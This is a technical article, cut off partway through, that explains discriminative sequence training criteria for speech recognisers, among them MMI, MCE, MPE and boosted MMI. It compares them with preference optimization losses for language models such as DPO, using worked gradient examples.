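# Lessons for preference optimization from discriminative sequence training in speech recognition

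## Speech recognisers, language models and likelihood training

Discriminative sequence training is a family of methods for training speech recognisers, the programs that turn recorded speech into text. It raises the score of the correct, human-written transcript above the scores of competitors, the wrong transcripts that the recogniser also scores highly. Preference optimization similarly trains a large language model on pairs of outputs to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Both methods usually start from a model already trained by maximum likelihood (making the training examples as probable as possible), and in both, researchers must decide which bad outputs to penalise, how strongly, and how to prevent overfitting. Speech researchers have run controlled experiments on those decisions since the 1980s, on a task where errors are easy to count, whereas direct preference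 optimization (DPO), the best-known preference method, dates only from 2023.

### From sound to words

*The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition* (Gales and Young, 2008) describes the classical recogniser in detail. Every 10 milliseconds, the recogniser takes a frame of about 25 milliseconds from the recording and reduces it to a vector of around 40 numbers, which summarise the spectrum and how it is changing. Three seconds of speech become a sequence of 300 vectors, $Y = y_1, \dots, y_T$.

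Phones, the basic sounds of a language, link the frames to words. English has about 40 of them, and "bat" is made up of /b/ /ae/ /t/. A pronunciation dictionary lists the phones of every word, so the recogniser can write any candidate transcript $w$ as a string of phones.

Each phone has its own small hidden Markov model (HMM), usually with three states, which correspond roughly to the start, middle and end of the sound. An HMM is a simple account of how the audio came about. At every frame the model stays where it is or moves to a connected state, with a fixed probability $a_{ij}$ of going from state $i$ to state $j$, and the state it lands in produces one frame from its own distribution $b_j(y)$. The states are "hidden" because the recording contains only the frames, with no label for which state produced which. For one path $\theta$ through the states of a transcript,

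$$p(Y, \theta \mid w) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} a_{\theta_{t-1}\theta_t}\, b_{\theta_t}(y_t),$$

and summing over all paths gives $p(Y \mid w)$, the likelihood of the audio given the words. This part of the system is the acoustic model.

In the simplest version, each $b_j$ is a single Gaussian. Real data has several peaks because of differences in speaker, accent and gender, so systems moved to mixtures of Gaussians. Neural networks later replaced the mixtures in scoring states frame by frame, while the rest of the HMM stayed much the same. A phone's sound also depends on its neighbours. The dictionary gives "mood" and "cool" the same vowel, for example, but the surrounding consonants change how it sounds. Large systems therefore model each phone separately for every pair of neighbours. With 40 phones, this would need 64,000 models, but similar models share states, which leaves between 1,000 and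 10,000 distinct states.

The language model supplies $P(w)$, the probability of the words before anyone has heard the audio. In classical systems it is an N-gram model: each word depends only on the one to three words before it, and the probabilities come from counts in a large body of text. By Bayes' rule the recogniser should output

$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_w \; p(Y \mid w)\, P(w).$$

In practice, engineers multiply the log of $P(w)$ by a constant, typically between 8 and 20, and add a penalty for each word. Woodland and Povey, in *Large Scale MMIE Training for Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition*, attribute the need for the constant mainly to invalid modelling assumptions, which make the HMM underestimate the probability of a sequence of frames. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, but the HMM scores each one as independent evidence, so without the constant the acoustic score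 would outweigh the language model score.

The search cannot score every possible sentence, because a vocabulary of 27,000 words allows about $2 \times 10^{44}$ ten-word sentences. Instead, the decoder, the program that does the search, works through the recording frame by frame, keeps only the best path into each state, and drops paths whose scores fall too far below the best.

### Word error rate and lattices

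The standard measure of a recogniser is its word error rate (WER), which is the number of substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn the correct transcript into the output, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If the correct transcript is "I have it very often" and the output is "I move it often", there is one substitution and one deletion in five words, so the WER is 40%. Because insertions count, WER can exceed 100%.

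A decoder can also return its runners-up. One way is a list of the best few hundred transcripts, but most entries on such a list differ by only a word or two. A lattice stores the same information more compactly, as a graph. Its nodes are points in time, each arc between two nodes is a word with its acoustic and language-model scores, and every path from left to right is a transcript. A simplified version of Gales and Young's example looks like this:

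I → {have | move} → it → {very | veal} → {often | fine | fast}

Nine arcs represent 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 transcripts, and each further choice multiplies the number of transcripts while adding only a few arcs. In real lattices, the word "have" may appear on several arcs because the decoder tried several start and end times for it.

Discriminative training needs lattices because it compares the correct transcript with everything else the recogniser might have output. The denominator of the training criterion is a sum over all possible transcripts, including the correct one, and a lattice gives a good approximation to this sum. Woodland and Povey made their lattices by running a likelihood-trained recogniser once over all the training data. On a 550 MHz Pentium III this took about five times as long as the recordings, or some 55 days on one machine for their largest set of 265 hours. They then marked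 the phones and their time boundaries on each arc and reused the lattices in every round of training.

A lattice may lack the correct transcript, so in *Minimum Phone Error and I-Smoothing for Improved Discriminative Training*, Povey and Woodland add it when it is missing. Lattices do, however, contain much better transcripts than the recogniser's first choice. On an 18-hour training set, Woodland and Povey measured a word error rate of 24.6% for the top-scoring transcripts and 6.2% for the paths with the fewest errors in the same lattices. The lattices contained most of the correct words, but the model ranked the better paths too low.

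### Maximum likelihood and the case against it

Training sets the acoustic model's parameters $\lambda$, chiefly the means and variances of the Gaussians. Maximum likelihood training chooses them to maximise

$$F_{\mathrm{ML}}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \log p\big(Y^{(r)} \mid w^{(r)}; \lambda\big),$$

where $w^{(r)}$ is the correct transcript of training utterance $r$. The usual method, the Baum–Welch algorithm, alternates between two steps. It strings together the phone models of the correct transcript and works out $\gamma_j(t)$, the probability that state $j$ produced frame $t$. Then it moves each state's mean to the weighted average of the frames, $\sum_t \gamma_j(t)\, y_t / \sum_t \gamma_j(t)$, and adjusts the other parameters in the same spirit. The likelihood rises with every round until it reaches a local maximum. Fewer than five rounds usually suffice, according to Normandin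 (1991), in *Hidden Markov Models, Maximum Mutual Information Estimation, and the Speech Recognition Problem*, a thesis that credits this cheap procedure with much of the HMM's popularity.

$F_{\mathrm{ML}}$ does not include the scores of competing transcripts. Suppose the correct transcript of an utterance has a log score of −500 and its nearest competitor −503, so the recogniser chooses correctly. The two transcripts share most of their phones, so training changes both scores. If a round of training raises them to −490 and −488, the log-likelihood rises by ten, but the recogniser now chooses the competitor.

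The case for maximum likelihood training comes from decision theory. A recogniser that always picks the transcript with the highest true probability given the audio makes the fewest sentence errors possible. If the true distribution of speech belongs to the family of models in use, and there is enough data, maximum likelihood will find that distribution and therefore the best recogniser. Nádas (1983), in *A decision theorectic formulation of a training problem in speech recognition*, formalised part of this argument and defended maximum likelihood by showing that, under certain assumptions, it beats conditional maximum likelihood, which maximises the probability of the words given the audio.

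Those assumptions fail for speech. Given the state, an HMM treats each centisecond of audio as independent of the one before, and Normandin calls HMMs "notoriously poor speech models" as accounts of how people produce speech. Juang, Chou and Lee (1997), in *Minimum Classification Error Rate Methods for Speech Recognition*, add that designers often choose a distribution for its mathematical tractability, and that training data are always inadequate. When the family of distributions is wrong, maximum likelihood training still finds parameters that give the audio a high likelihood, but a high likelihood no longer implies few errors. The parameters may describe features of the sound that do not help distinguish one word from another.

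This misspecification argument was the original reason for trying an alternative to likelihood training. In *Maximum mutual information estimation of hidden Markov model parameters for speech recognition* (1986), Bahl, Brown and colleagues at IBM proposed maximising the probability of the correct transcript given the audio, an objective that had done worse than likelihood under Nádas's assumptions. According to Normandin, they cut errors by 18% on a 2,000-word task in which one speaker said one word at a time.

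Jiang (2010), in *Discriminative training of HMMs for automatic speech recognition*, credits a 1988 paper by Nádas and colleagues with proving the conditional criterion superior when the modelling assumptions are wrong. Normandin reads the same work more narrowly, as showing that in toy problems with known parameters, the conditional criterion sometimes reaches the best possible decoder where likelihood does not. This seems the safer reading, because Gopalakrishnan and colleagues built other toy problems in which both criteria fail and a third method succeeds. Likelihood training therefore loses its guarantee when the model is wrong, but no particular alternative gains one.

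The early experiments gave the argument some support, but their results were mixed. In 1987 Peter Brown, one of the IBM group, found that the new criterion helped with continuous distributions such as Gaussians and hurt with discrete ones, which store a probability for each of a finite set of sounds. His explanation, which fits the argument, was that discrete distributions assume nothing about shape, so there was no wrong assumption to make up for. But shape cannot be the full explanation, because discrete HMMs still assume independent frames, and a year later Bernard Merialdo applied the criterion successfully to discrete models.

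The shortage of data also weakens the case for likelihood training, but it does not clearly favour discriminative training. Gales and Young report that discriminative criteria overfit more readily than likelihood.

### From MMI to end-to-end recognisers

Speech researchers spent the following decades changing what to compare the correct transcript with, and what to count as an error. The main steps were:

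- **1986:** Bahl and colleagues introduce maximum mutual information (MMI) training, which raises the log probability of the correct transcript given the audio.
- **1992:** Juang and Katagiri publish minimum classification error (MCE) training, which minimises a smooth count of the sentences in which a competitor wins.
- **1997:** Valtchev and colleagues at Cambridge use lattices to make MMI affordable for large vocabularies.
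- **2002:** Povey and Woodland introduce minimum phone error (MPE) training, which maximises expected accuracy counted in phones.
- **2009 to 2013:** Kingsbury, Veselý and others carry lattice-based training over to neural networks. *A Distributed Optimisation Framework Combining Natural Gradient with Hessian-Free* (2021) notes that these networks often start from cross-entropy training, that is, maximum likelihood on a label for each frame.
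- **2016:** Lattice-free MMI replaces the separate lattice for each utterance with one compact graph of phone sequences.
- **Late 2010s:** Minimum word error rate (MWER) training reaches end-to-end models, single networks that write text directly from audio. It minimises the expected number of word errors over a list of outputs.

### Language models and preference pairs

Modern language models and the N-gram component of a recogniser are both called language models, and both assign probabilities to strings of words, but a modern one is a large neural network that produces the output without other components. Given a prompt $x$, it writes an output $y$ one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. After the model has learned from a very large body of text, researchers train it further to follow instructions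 and behave as people want, which they call alignment. *Value Drifts* (2025) gives the common order as supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimization.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on good outputs by minimising $-\log P(y \mid x)$, the loss that *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) uses for its baseline. This is also maximum likelihood training, but it affects competing outputs differently from maximum likelihood training in speech recognition. An HMM can raise the likelihood of the audio under one transcript without lowering it under any other. A language model's probabilities for all the possible outputs to a prompt sum to one, so raising the probability of a good output lowers the total probability of the others. A particular bad output can still become more probable, for instance because it shares most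 of its wording with the good one, and the loss has no term that penalises that output specifically.

In preference optimization, each training example has a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected output. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of one model built more than 100,000 such pairs. For writing tasks, they sampled several responses from their own model, scored them with a reward model (a network that rates outputs), and paired them by score. For instructions with definite constraints, such as a length limit, people made and labelled the pairs. For safety, the rejected output was the fine-tuned model's ordinary response and the chosen output was a refusal. The developers tried refusals written by people and refusals generated by the model under a system prompt with an instruction to refuse, and adopted the model's refusals.

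Other pairs look more like speech data. In the small-model study, the chosen text for generation tasks is the continuation in the dataset and the rejected text is a model's output, similar to pairing a human transcript with a recogniser's mistakes. However, a transcript is right or very nearly right, while a chosen output usually only has to be better than the rejected one. The Index developers remark that open-ended writing rarely has a single best answer.

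The objection to likelihood training is also different for language models. HMMs are too rigid to describe speech, but few people would say that a large neural network is too rigid to describe text. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) gives a simpler reason for going beyond fine-tuning, which is that fine-tuning never explicitly contrasts desired with undesired behaviour. This overlaps with the speech researchers' point about missing competitors but does not depend on the model family being wrong.

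A pair also shows only which output is better, not how probable either should be, so a model could satisfy it by drifting far from what it had already learned. Many preference methods therefore measure change against a reference model, typically a frozen copy of the model from before this training began. Suppose the copy gives the chosen output a log probability of −40 and the rejected one −35, and the model in training now gives them −38 and −37. The chosen output has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 2, so the chosen output is ahead by 4 relative to the copy, although the rejected output is still more probable. DPO uses this relative lead. Older methods that train against a reward model usually use the frozen copy to compute a penalty that grows as the model's outputs move away from it. SimPO, one of the methods that *Value Drifts* compares, has no reference model.

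## The discriminative criteria and their gradients

A preference pair contains two outputs, whereas a lattice may contain thousands of transcripts of one utterance. A discriminative criterion combines the scores of all these transcripts into a single number that training optimizes. Its gradient determines whether a training step raises or lowers each transcript's score, and how strongly. The criteria that matter most here are MMI, boosted MMI, MCE, MPE and the closely related sMBR. They differ mainly in how they distribute these changes among the transcripts.

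### Posteriors and the acoustic scale

For an utterance with audio $Y$, let the log score of a transcript $w$ be

$$g(w) = \log p(Y \mid w) + c \log P(w),$$

where $p(Y \mid w)$ is the acoustic likelihood, $P(w)$ the language model probability, and $c$ the language model's multiplier, typically 8 to 20. The posterior of $w$ is its share of the total:

$$P_\kappa(w) = \frac{e^{\kappa g(w)}}{\sum_v e^{\kappa g(v)}}.$$

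The sum over $v$ is the denominator. The acoustic scale $\kappa$, a positive number usually well below 1, flattens the posterior distribution over transcripts. Suppose the correct transcript leads its only competitor by 30 in log score. With $\kappa = 1$, the competitor's posterior is about one in ten trillion, so it would have almost no effect on training. Setting $\kappa = 1/15$ shrinks the lead to 2 and raises the competitor's posterior to 12%.

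In *Penalty Function Maximization for Large Margin HMM Training*, Saon and Povey normally set $\kappa$ to $1/c$, for example 1/15, which shrinks the acoustic score and restores the original language model probability. Povey and Woodland use the same setting and explain that scaling increases the effective amount of confusable data, which helps the trained model on new speech.

All the gradients below follow from one fact about posteriors. If the score of $w$ rises slightly, the posterior of $v$ changes at the rate

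$$\frac{\partial P_\kappa(v)}{\partial g(w)} = \kappa\, P_\kappa(v)\,\big(\mathbb{1}[v = w] - P_\kappa(w)\big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The posterior of $w$ goes up, and every other posterior goes down in proportion to its size.

As an example, take an utterance with three plausible transcripts, and set $\kappa = 1$ to keep the arithmetic simple.

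| Transcript | Posterior | Correct words |
|---|---|---|
| move it fast (the correct transcript) | 0.5 | 3 |
| have it fast | 0.3 | 2 |
| have it fine | 0.2 | 1 |

### Maximum mutual information

MMI training maximises the log posterior of the correct transcript $w^{(r)}$, summed over the training utterances $r$:

$$F_{\mathrm{MMI}} = \sum_r \log P_\kappa\big(w^{(r)}\big).$$

For one utterance with correct transcript $w^*$, the gradient is

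$$\frac{\partial F_{\mathrm{MMI}}}{\partial g(w)} = \kappa\,\big(\mathbb{1}[w = w^*] - P_\kappa(w)\big).$$

In the example, this is +0.50 for "move it fast", −0.30 for "have it fast" and −0.20 for "have it fine". The gradient pushes each competitor down by its posterior, however many errors it contains.

A recogniser cannot change these three scores independently, because the transcripts share words. If the lattice has one arc for each word, the push on a word is the sum of the pushes on the transcripts that contain it. The push is +0.50 on "move", −0.50 on "have", +0.20 on "fast" and −0.20 on "fine". The word "it" gets exactly zero because it occurs in all three transcripts, so modelling it better would not change their order.

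The same cancellation happens in each frame. Let $\gamma^{\mathrm{num}}_j(t)$ be the probability that HMM state $j$ produced frame $t$ given the correct transcript, which is the occupancy that the Baum–Welch algorithm computes. Let $\gamma^{\mathrm{den}}_j(t)$ be the same probability averaged over all transcripts in the denominator, weighted by their posteriors. The gradient on the state's log-likelihood is then

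$$\frac{\partial F_{\mathrm{MMI}}}{\partial \log b_j(y_t)} = \kappa\,\big(\gamma^{\mathrm{num}}_j(t) - \gamma^{\mathrm{den}}_j(t)\big),$$

the correct-transcript occupancy minus the denominator occupancy. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$, Povey and Woodland use these differences in the update

$$\mu_{\mathrm{new}} = \frac{\sum_t \big(\gamma^{\mathrm{num}}(t) - \gamma^{\mathrm{den}}(t)\big)\, y_t + D\mu}{\sum_t \big(\gamma^{\mathrm{num}}(t) - \gamma^{\mathrm{den}}(t)\big) + D}.$$

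Without the denominator occupancies and the constant $D$, this is the maximum likelihood update, a weighted average of the frames. The denominator terms move the mean away from frames that the recogniser wrongly assigns to the state. A larger $D$ keeps the mean closer to its old value, so $D$ acts as an inverse step size. Macherey notes in *Discriminative Training and Acoustic Modeling for Automatic Speech Recognition* (thesis, RWTH Aachen, 2010) that values of $D$ large enough to guarantee improvement usually make training too slow. Practitioners often choose smaller values and give up the guarantee.

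In neural recognisers, cross-entropy training on frame labels gives each network output, before normalisation, a gradient equal to the label (1 if the frame is labelled with that state, 0 otherwise) minus the network's own probability for the state. The textbook chapter *Deep Neural Network Sequence-Discriminative Training* derives the MMI gradient, which instead subtracts the denominator occupancy $\gamma^{\mathrm{den}}_j(t)$ from the label and multiplies the result by $\kappa$. The network's probability depends only on the audio around the frame, while the denominator occupancy also depends on the dictionary, the language model and the rest of the sentence. If the network confuses two sounds but the language model already rules out the wrong word, the cross-entropy gradient still acts to correct the confusion, while the MMI gradient is small.

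### Minimum classification error

Bahl and colleagues' MMI criterion measures probability, but a recogniser's users care about errors. The number of wrongly recognised sentences has no useful gradient, so it is hard to minimise directly. It stays constant under most small changes to the parameters and jumps when two transcripts swap ranks.

Juang and colleagues make the count smooth in three steps. They compute a score for every candidate, combine the scores into a misclassification measure $d$ that is positive when the competitors win, and pass $d$ through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Their general measure averages over the competitors and has an exponent that controls how much the strongest ones dominate. In the limit only the best competitor $w'$ remains. McDermott and Hazen, in *Minimum Classification Error Training of Landmark Models for Real-Time Continuous Speech Recognition*,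 use this simpler version:

$$d = g(w') - g(w^*), \qquad \ell = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha d}}.$$

The slope $\alpha$ sets how sharply the curve rises from 0 to 1. Training minimises the sum of $\ell$ over utterances. For each utterance, this pushes the correct transcript's score up with weight $\alpha\,\ell(1-\ell)$ and the best competitor's score down with the same weight.

In the example, "have it fast" is the best competitor. With slope 1, $\ell = 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375$, and the pushes are +0.23 and −0.23. "Have it fine" gets no push. The factor $\ell(1-\ell)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the two transcripts score equally, and it falls towards zero as the gap between them grows. MCE training therefore concentrates on utterances near the boundary between correct and incorrect recognition.

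The slope has much the same effect as $\kappa$. Whole-sentence scores can differ by hundreds or thousands, so a slope of 1 would put nearly every utterance on a flat part of the sigmoid. Macherey illustrates the sigmoid for score differences from −10,000 to 10,000, with a slope below 0.001.

MCE and MMI are closer than their histories suggest. He and Deng (2008), in *Discriminative Learning*, show that with slope 1 and the summed scores of all the competitors in place of the best one, the MCE loss is

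$$\ell = 1 - P(w^*).$$

MCE then maximises the sum of the correct transcripts' posteriors, while MMI maximises the sum of their logarithms. The MCE gradient for an utterance is the MMI gradient multiplied by the correct transcript's posterior, $P(w^*)$. In the example, the MCE gradient is +0.25, −0.15 and −0.10.

### Minimum phone error and sMBR

MPE training maximises the expected accuracy of the transcripts:

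$$F_{\mathrm{MPE}} = \sum_r \sum_w P_\kappa(w)\, A\big(w, w^{(r)}\big).$$

$A(w, w^{(r)})$ is the number of correct phones in $w$ minus the number of inserted ones. Writing $A(w)$ for the accuracy in one utterance and $\bar{A} = \sum_v P_\kappa(v) A(v)$ for its average, the rule for posteriors gives

$$\frac{\partial F_{\mathrm{MPE}}}{\partial g(w)} = \kappa\, P_\kappa(w)\,\big(A(w) - \bar{A}\big).$$

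Training pushes a transcript up if its accuracy is above the current average and down if it is below, with a strength proportional to its posterior. Povey and Woodland also define a word-level version, minimum word error, with the same algebra. In the example, the average word accuracy is 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.3, so the gradients are +0.35, −0.09 and −0.26. "Have it fast" is more probable than "have it fine", but training pushes it down less because it is nearly right.

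If the recogniser does worse and the posteriors are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the average accuracy falls to 1.5 and "have it fast" is now better than average. Its MPE gradient is +0.15, the same as the correct transcript's, and the gradient for "have it fine" is −0.30. The MMI gradients are +0.90, −0.30 and −0.60, so MMI still lowers "have it fast".

Raising the near miss does little harm despite its known error, because the word-level sums mostly raise the part it gets right. The wrong word, "have", occurs in both competitors, so its total is +0.15 − 0.30 = −0.15, and training still lowers it. "Fast", which is correct, gets +0.15 from each of the two transcripts that contain it, for a total of +0.30.

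Povey and Woodland compute this on a lattice by multiplying each phone arc's posterior by the difference between the average accuracy of transcripts through that arc and the average accuracy of the whole lattice. This requires the accuracy of each arc separately. Exact accuracy would require aligning every transcript with the correct one, so they estimate it from time overlap. If an arc covers a fraction $e$ of a phone in the correct transcript, it scores $-1 + 2e$ when the two phones are the same and $-1 + e$ when they differ, and its accuracy is the highest of these scores. In one of their examples, the correct phones are a, b, c and the hypothesis is a, b, b, d. The exact accuracy is 1 (two correct minus one inserted), and the estimate is 0.85.

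sMBR avoids that approximation by counting frames. $A$ is the number of frames in which the transcript's HMM state matches the state in the correct transcript. For a state $j$ at frame $t$, the gradient is

$$\kappa\,\gamma_j(t)\,\big(\bar{A}_j(t) - \bar{A}\big),$$

where $\gamma_j(t)$ is the posterior probability of being in the state, $\bar{A}_j(t)$ is the average accuracy of all paths through it at that time, and $\bar{A}$ is the average over all paths. A frame count gives longer sounds more weight than shorter ones, while a phone count treats them equally.

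### Whole sentences and their parts

He and Deng put the criteria into a common form that makes the unit of counting explicit. Let $s_1, \dots, s_R$ be one candidate transcript for each of the $R$ training utterances, and $p(s_1, \dots, s_R)$ their joint probability with all the audio. Then each criterion can be written as

$$O = \frac{\sum_{s_1,\dots,s_R} p(s_1,\dots,s_R)\; C(s_1,\dots,s_R)}{\sum_{s_1,\dots,s_R} p(s_1,\dots,s_R)},$$

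which is the expected value of a count $C$. For MCE, $C$ is the number of sentences that are entirely correct. For MPE, it is the total phone accuracy. For MMI (after taking the exponential, which does not move the maximum), $C$ is 1 if every sentence in the training set is correct and 0 otherwise.

Only MPE's count gives partial credit, and this affects which model scores higher. Suppose one model makes a single error in each of two sentences, and another makes five errors in one sentence and none in the other. Counting whole sentences favours the second model because it gets one sentence right, even though it makes five errors and the first model makes two. He and Deng warn that MCE tends to concentrate errors in a few sentences.

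They also rank MMI below the other criteria because a single wrong sentence makes its count zero, but this overstates the difference. Training uses the logarithm of the product, which is a sum over utterances, so an error in one utterance does not affect the gradient of another. MMI also rewards parts of a sentence indirectly, through the cancellation that gave the word "it" a gradient of zero. However, MMI does not distinguish a competitor with one error from a competitor with ten if their posteriors are equal.

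Povey and Woodland also object that under MCE the weight of each frame depends on how the recordings happened to be cut into utterances. Suppose the recogniser scores two utterances independently and gives each correct transcript a posterior of 0.6. Under the slope-1 form of MCE with all competitors, the upward push on each correct transcript is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the recordings are joined into one utterance, the posterior of the whole correct transcript is 0.36. The push on the first half drops to 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144, because getting the first half right now counts only if the second half is right too. Under MMI the push is 0.4 before and after joining, because the logarithm turns the product of posteriors into a sum. MPE is also unaffected, because the expected accuracies of the two halves add.

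### Boosted MMI and margins

Povey, Kanevsky and colleagues (2008), in *Boosted MMI for model and feature-space discriminative training*, added MPE's measure of accuracy to MMI. They multiply each transcript's weight in the denominator by a factor that falls as its accuracy rises:

$$F_{\mathrm{bMMI}} = \sum_r \log \frac{e^{\kappa g(w^{(r)})}}{\sum_w e^{\kappa g(w)}\, e^{-b A(w,\, w^{(r)})}}.$$

The boosting factor $b$ is typically 0.5, and $b = 0$ gives ordinary MMI. The gradient is again $\kappa$ times the difference between the correct transcript's indicator and a posterior, but the posterior now includes the boost. Boosting adds little computation, because the program only has to adjust each lattice arc's score according to the arc's accuracy.

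In the example with posteriors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the boosted posteriors are about 0.325, 0.322 and 0.353, so the gradients are about +0.675, −0.322 and −0.353. Ordinary MMI penalizes the more probable competitor, "have it fast", more than "have it fine", but boosted MMI penalizes "have it fine" slightly more because it has more errors.

A margin is a required lead: the correct transcript must beat a competitor by at least a given amount, not merely win. Saon and Povey derive boosted MMI from a margin that grows with the number of errors. They begin with the requirement that for every competitor $w$,

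$$\kappa g(w^*) - \kappa g(w) \geq \rho\, H(w),$$

where $H(w)$ is the number of frames in which the state differs from the correct one, and $\rho$ is the margin per wrong frame. All these conditions hold if $\kappa g(w^*)$ is at least as large as the maximum of $\kappa g(w) + \rho H(w)$. Replacing the maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, a smooth function slightly above it, gives

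$$\kappa g(w^*) - \log \sum_w e^{\kappa g(w) + \rho H(w)}.$$

This is boosted MMI with errors counted in frames. Adding $\rho$ for each error has the same effect on training as subtracting it for each correct unit, because the two differ by a constant.

In the example, "move it fast" leads "have it fast", which has one error, by log(0.5/0.3) = 0.51, and "have it fine", which has two, by log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. With $b = 0.5$, the required leads are 0.5 and 1.0. The first lead is just large enough and the second is slightly too small, so the three boosted posteriors are almost equal.

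In boosted MMI, engineers choose $b$ by trial. Saon and Povey add a term to the objective that rewards a larger $\rho$, so that the training data can guide the choice. On English and Arabic broadcast news, the objective peaked roughly where word error was lowest. Zhang, Manohar and colleagues later used boosted MMI without lattices to train newer neural recognisers in *On Lattice-Free Boosted MMI Training* (2021).

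McDermott, Watanabe and Nakamura, in *Margin-Space Integration of MPE Loss via Differencing of MMI Functionals*, found a direct link between margins and MPE. Let $E(w)$ be the number of errors in $w$. Up to a constant, the boosted MMI loss for one utterance is

$$L(b) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{w \neq w^*} e^{-\kappa [g(w^*) - g(w)] + b E(w)}\Big).$$

This loss, as a function of the correct transcript's lead over a single competitor, is a smooth version of the hinge loss from support vector machines. It is close to zero when the lead is much larger than the margin, and it rises almost linearly when the competitor is ahead. The derivative of $L$ with respect to $b$ is the expected number of errors, which is what MPE minimises. In the example, the slope at $b = 0$ is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7 errors, which equals three words minus the average accuracy of 2.3.

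A program can therefore approximate MPE by computing boosted MMI gradients at two nearby margins and subtracting one from the other. Widening the gap between the two margins gives a family of criteria that runs from MPE to boosted MMI. McDermott and colleagues tried several intermediate settings and found no clear gain over MPE or boosted MMI.

MCE can also have a margin, through an offset, normally zero, that moves the midpoint of its sigmoid. Yu, Deng and colleagues (2008), in *Large-Margin Minimum Classification Error Training*, interpret the offset as a soft margin and increase it gradually during training. With an offset of 0.5, an utterance counts as more than half an error until the correct transcript leads by 0.5. In the example the lead is 0.51, so the utterance is almost at the midpoint and the push rises from 0.23 to its maximum of 0.25. Unlike the margin in boosted MMI, this one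 does not depend on how many errors the competitor contains.

### Outliers and mistranscribed utterances

The criteria differ most on utterances that the recogniser gets badly wrong. The table shows how the gradients for "move it fast", "have it fast" and "have it fine", in that order, change as the posterior of the correct transcript falls. MCE here has slope 1 and uses only the best competitor.

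| Criterion | Posteriors 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Posteriors 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | Posteriors 0.001, 0.3, 0.699 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMI | +0.50, −0.30, −0.20 | +0.90, −0.30, −0.60 | +1.00, −0.30, −0.70 |
| Boosted MMI, b = 0.5 | +0.67, −0.32, −0.35 | +0.96, −0.22, −0.73 | +1.00, −0.21, −0.79 |
| MPE (counting words) | +0.35, −0.09, −0.26 | +0.15, +0.15, −0.30 | +0.00, +0.21, −0.21 |
| MCE | +0.23, −0.23, 0 | +0.12, 0, −0.12 | +0.00, 0, −0.00 |

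Suppose the speaker in the last column said "have it fine" and the transcriber typed "move it fast" by mistake. MMI training pushes the typed words up at almost full strength in every round until the recogniser assigns them a high posterior. The push never exceeds $\kappa$, but it does not shrink however implausible the transcript is. Macherey adds that a small increase in such a tiny posterior can greatly increase the objective. Raising a posterior from 0.001 to 0.002 adds 0.69 to the MMI criterion, more than raising another utterance's posterior from 0.51 to 1. Boosted MMI has the same weakness, because the boost only redistributes the downward push among the competitors.

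The MCE push in the same case is about 0.001, so the utterance has almost no effect on training. This protects the model from mistranscriptions and very noisy recordings. But the sigmoid depends only on the scores, and a correctly transcribed utterance in an unfamiliar accent may score just as badly. The recogniser would then learn little from the speech on which it most needs to improve.

Povey and Woodland describe MPE as less affected by outliers than MMI, but the table only partly supports this. The MPE gradient for the implausible transcript "move it fast" is almost zero. However, a plausible competitor also contains "fast", so MPE still raises "fast" and lowers "fine", which is wrong if the speaker said "fine". The MPE gradient disappears only when all the plausible transcripts are about equally accurate.

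These differences come down to how a criterion transforms the posterior of the correct transcript, and Macherey's general formula makes that a separate choice:

$$F = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} f\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa} \log \frac{\sum_w e^{\kappa g(w)}\, G(w, w^{(r)})}{\sum_{w \in M_r} e^{\kappa g(w)}}\right).$$

Here $M_r$ is the set of transcripts in the denominator, $G$ is the credit for each transcript, and $f$ is the smoothing function. MMI includes all transcripts in $M_r$, gives credit only to the correct one, and uses the identity for $f$, which leaves the logarithm unchanged. MCE excludes the correct transcript from $M_r$ and uses a sigmoid for $f$. MPE uses accuracy for $G$ and an exponential for $f$, which cancels the logarithm.

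Macherey's framework also includes criteria between MMI and MCE. One of them, the diversity index, maximises $(P^\rho - 1)/\rho$, where $P$ is the posterior of the correct transcript and $\rho$ is now a setting between 0 and 1 rather than a margin. With $\kappa = 1$, the push on the correct transcript is $P^\rho (1 - P)$. This approaches the MMI push as $\rho$ approaches 0, and at $\rho = 1$ it equals the MCE push with slope 1 and all competitors included. For a posterior of 0.001, $\rho = 0.5$ gives a push of about 0.03, compared with 1.0 for MMI and 0.001 for MCE. An engineer could therefore set $\rho$ according to how much they trust the hardest transcripts.

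McDermott and Hazen compared three shapes of the MCE loss on telephone calls to a weather information system: the sigmoid, a linear loss that gives every utterance equal weight in the gradient, and a version that trains only on utterances the recogniser gets wrong. The sigmoid had slightly fewer word errors than the linear loss, and both did much better than training on mistakes alone. In that experiment, widening the margin on utterances that were already correct mattered more than giving less weight to those too badly misrecognised to fix. But the training set excluded utterances with words outside the recogniser's vocabulary, which removed many of the unfixable cases, so the test probably understates the value of the sigmoid.

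## Preference losses written as speech criteria

The derivation of DPO starts from reinforcement learning and uses none of the speech criteria, but the DPO loss has the form of MMI with a single competitor, apart from a constant that depends on the reference model. Other preference methods correspond to MCE, large-margin training and MPE. Most of these correspondences come from comparing the formulas, not from the papers that introduced the losses.

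### From rewards to the DPO loss

In the older method, researchers train a reward model on people's preferences and then use reinforcement learning to find the language model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for output $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference model. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

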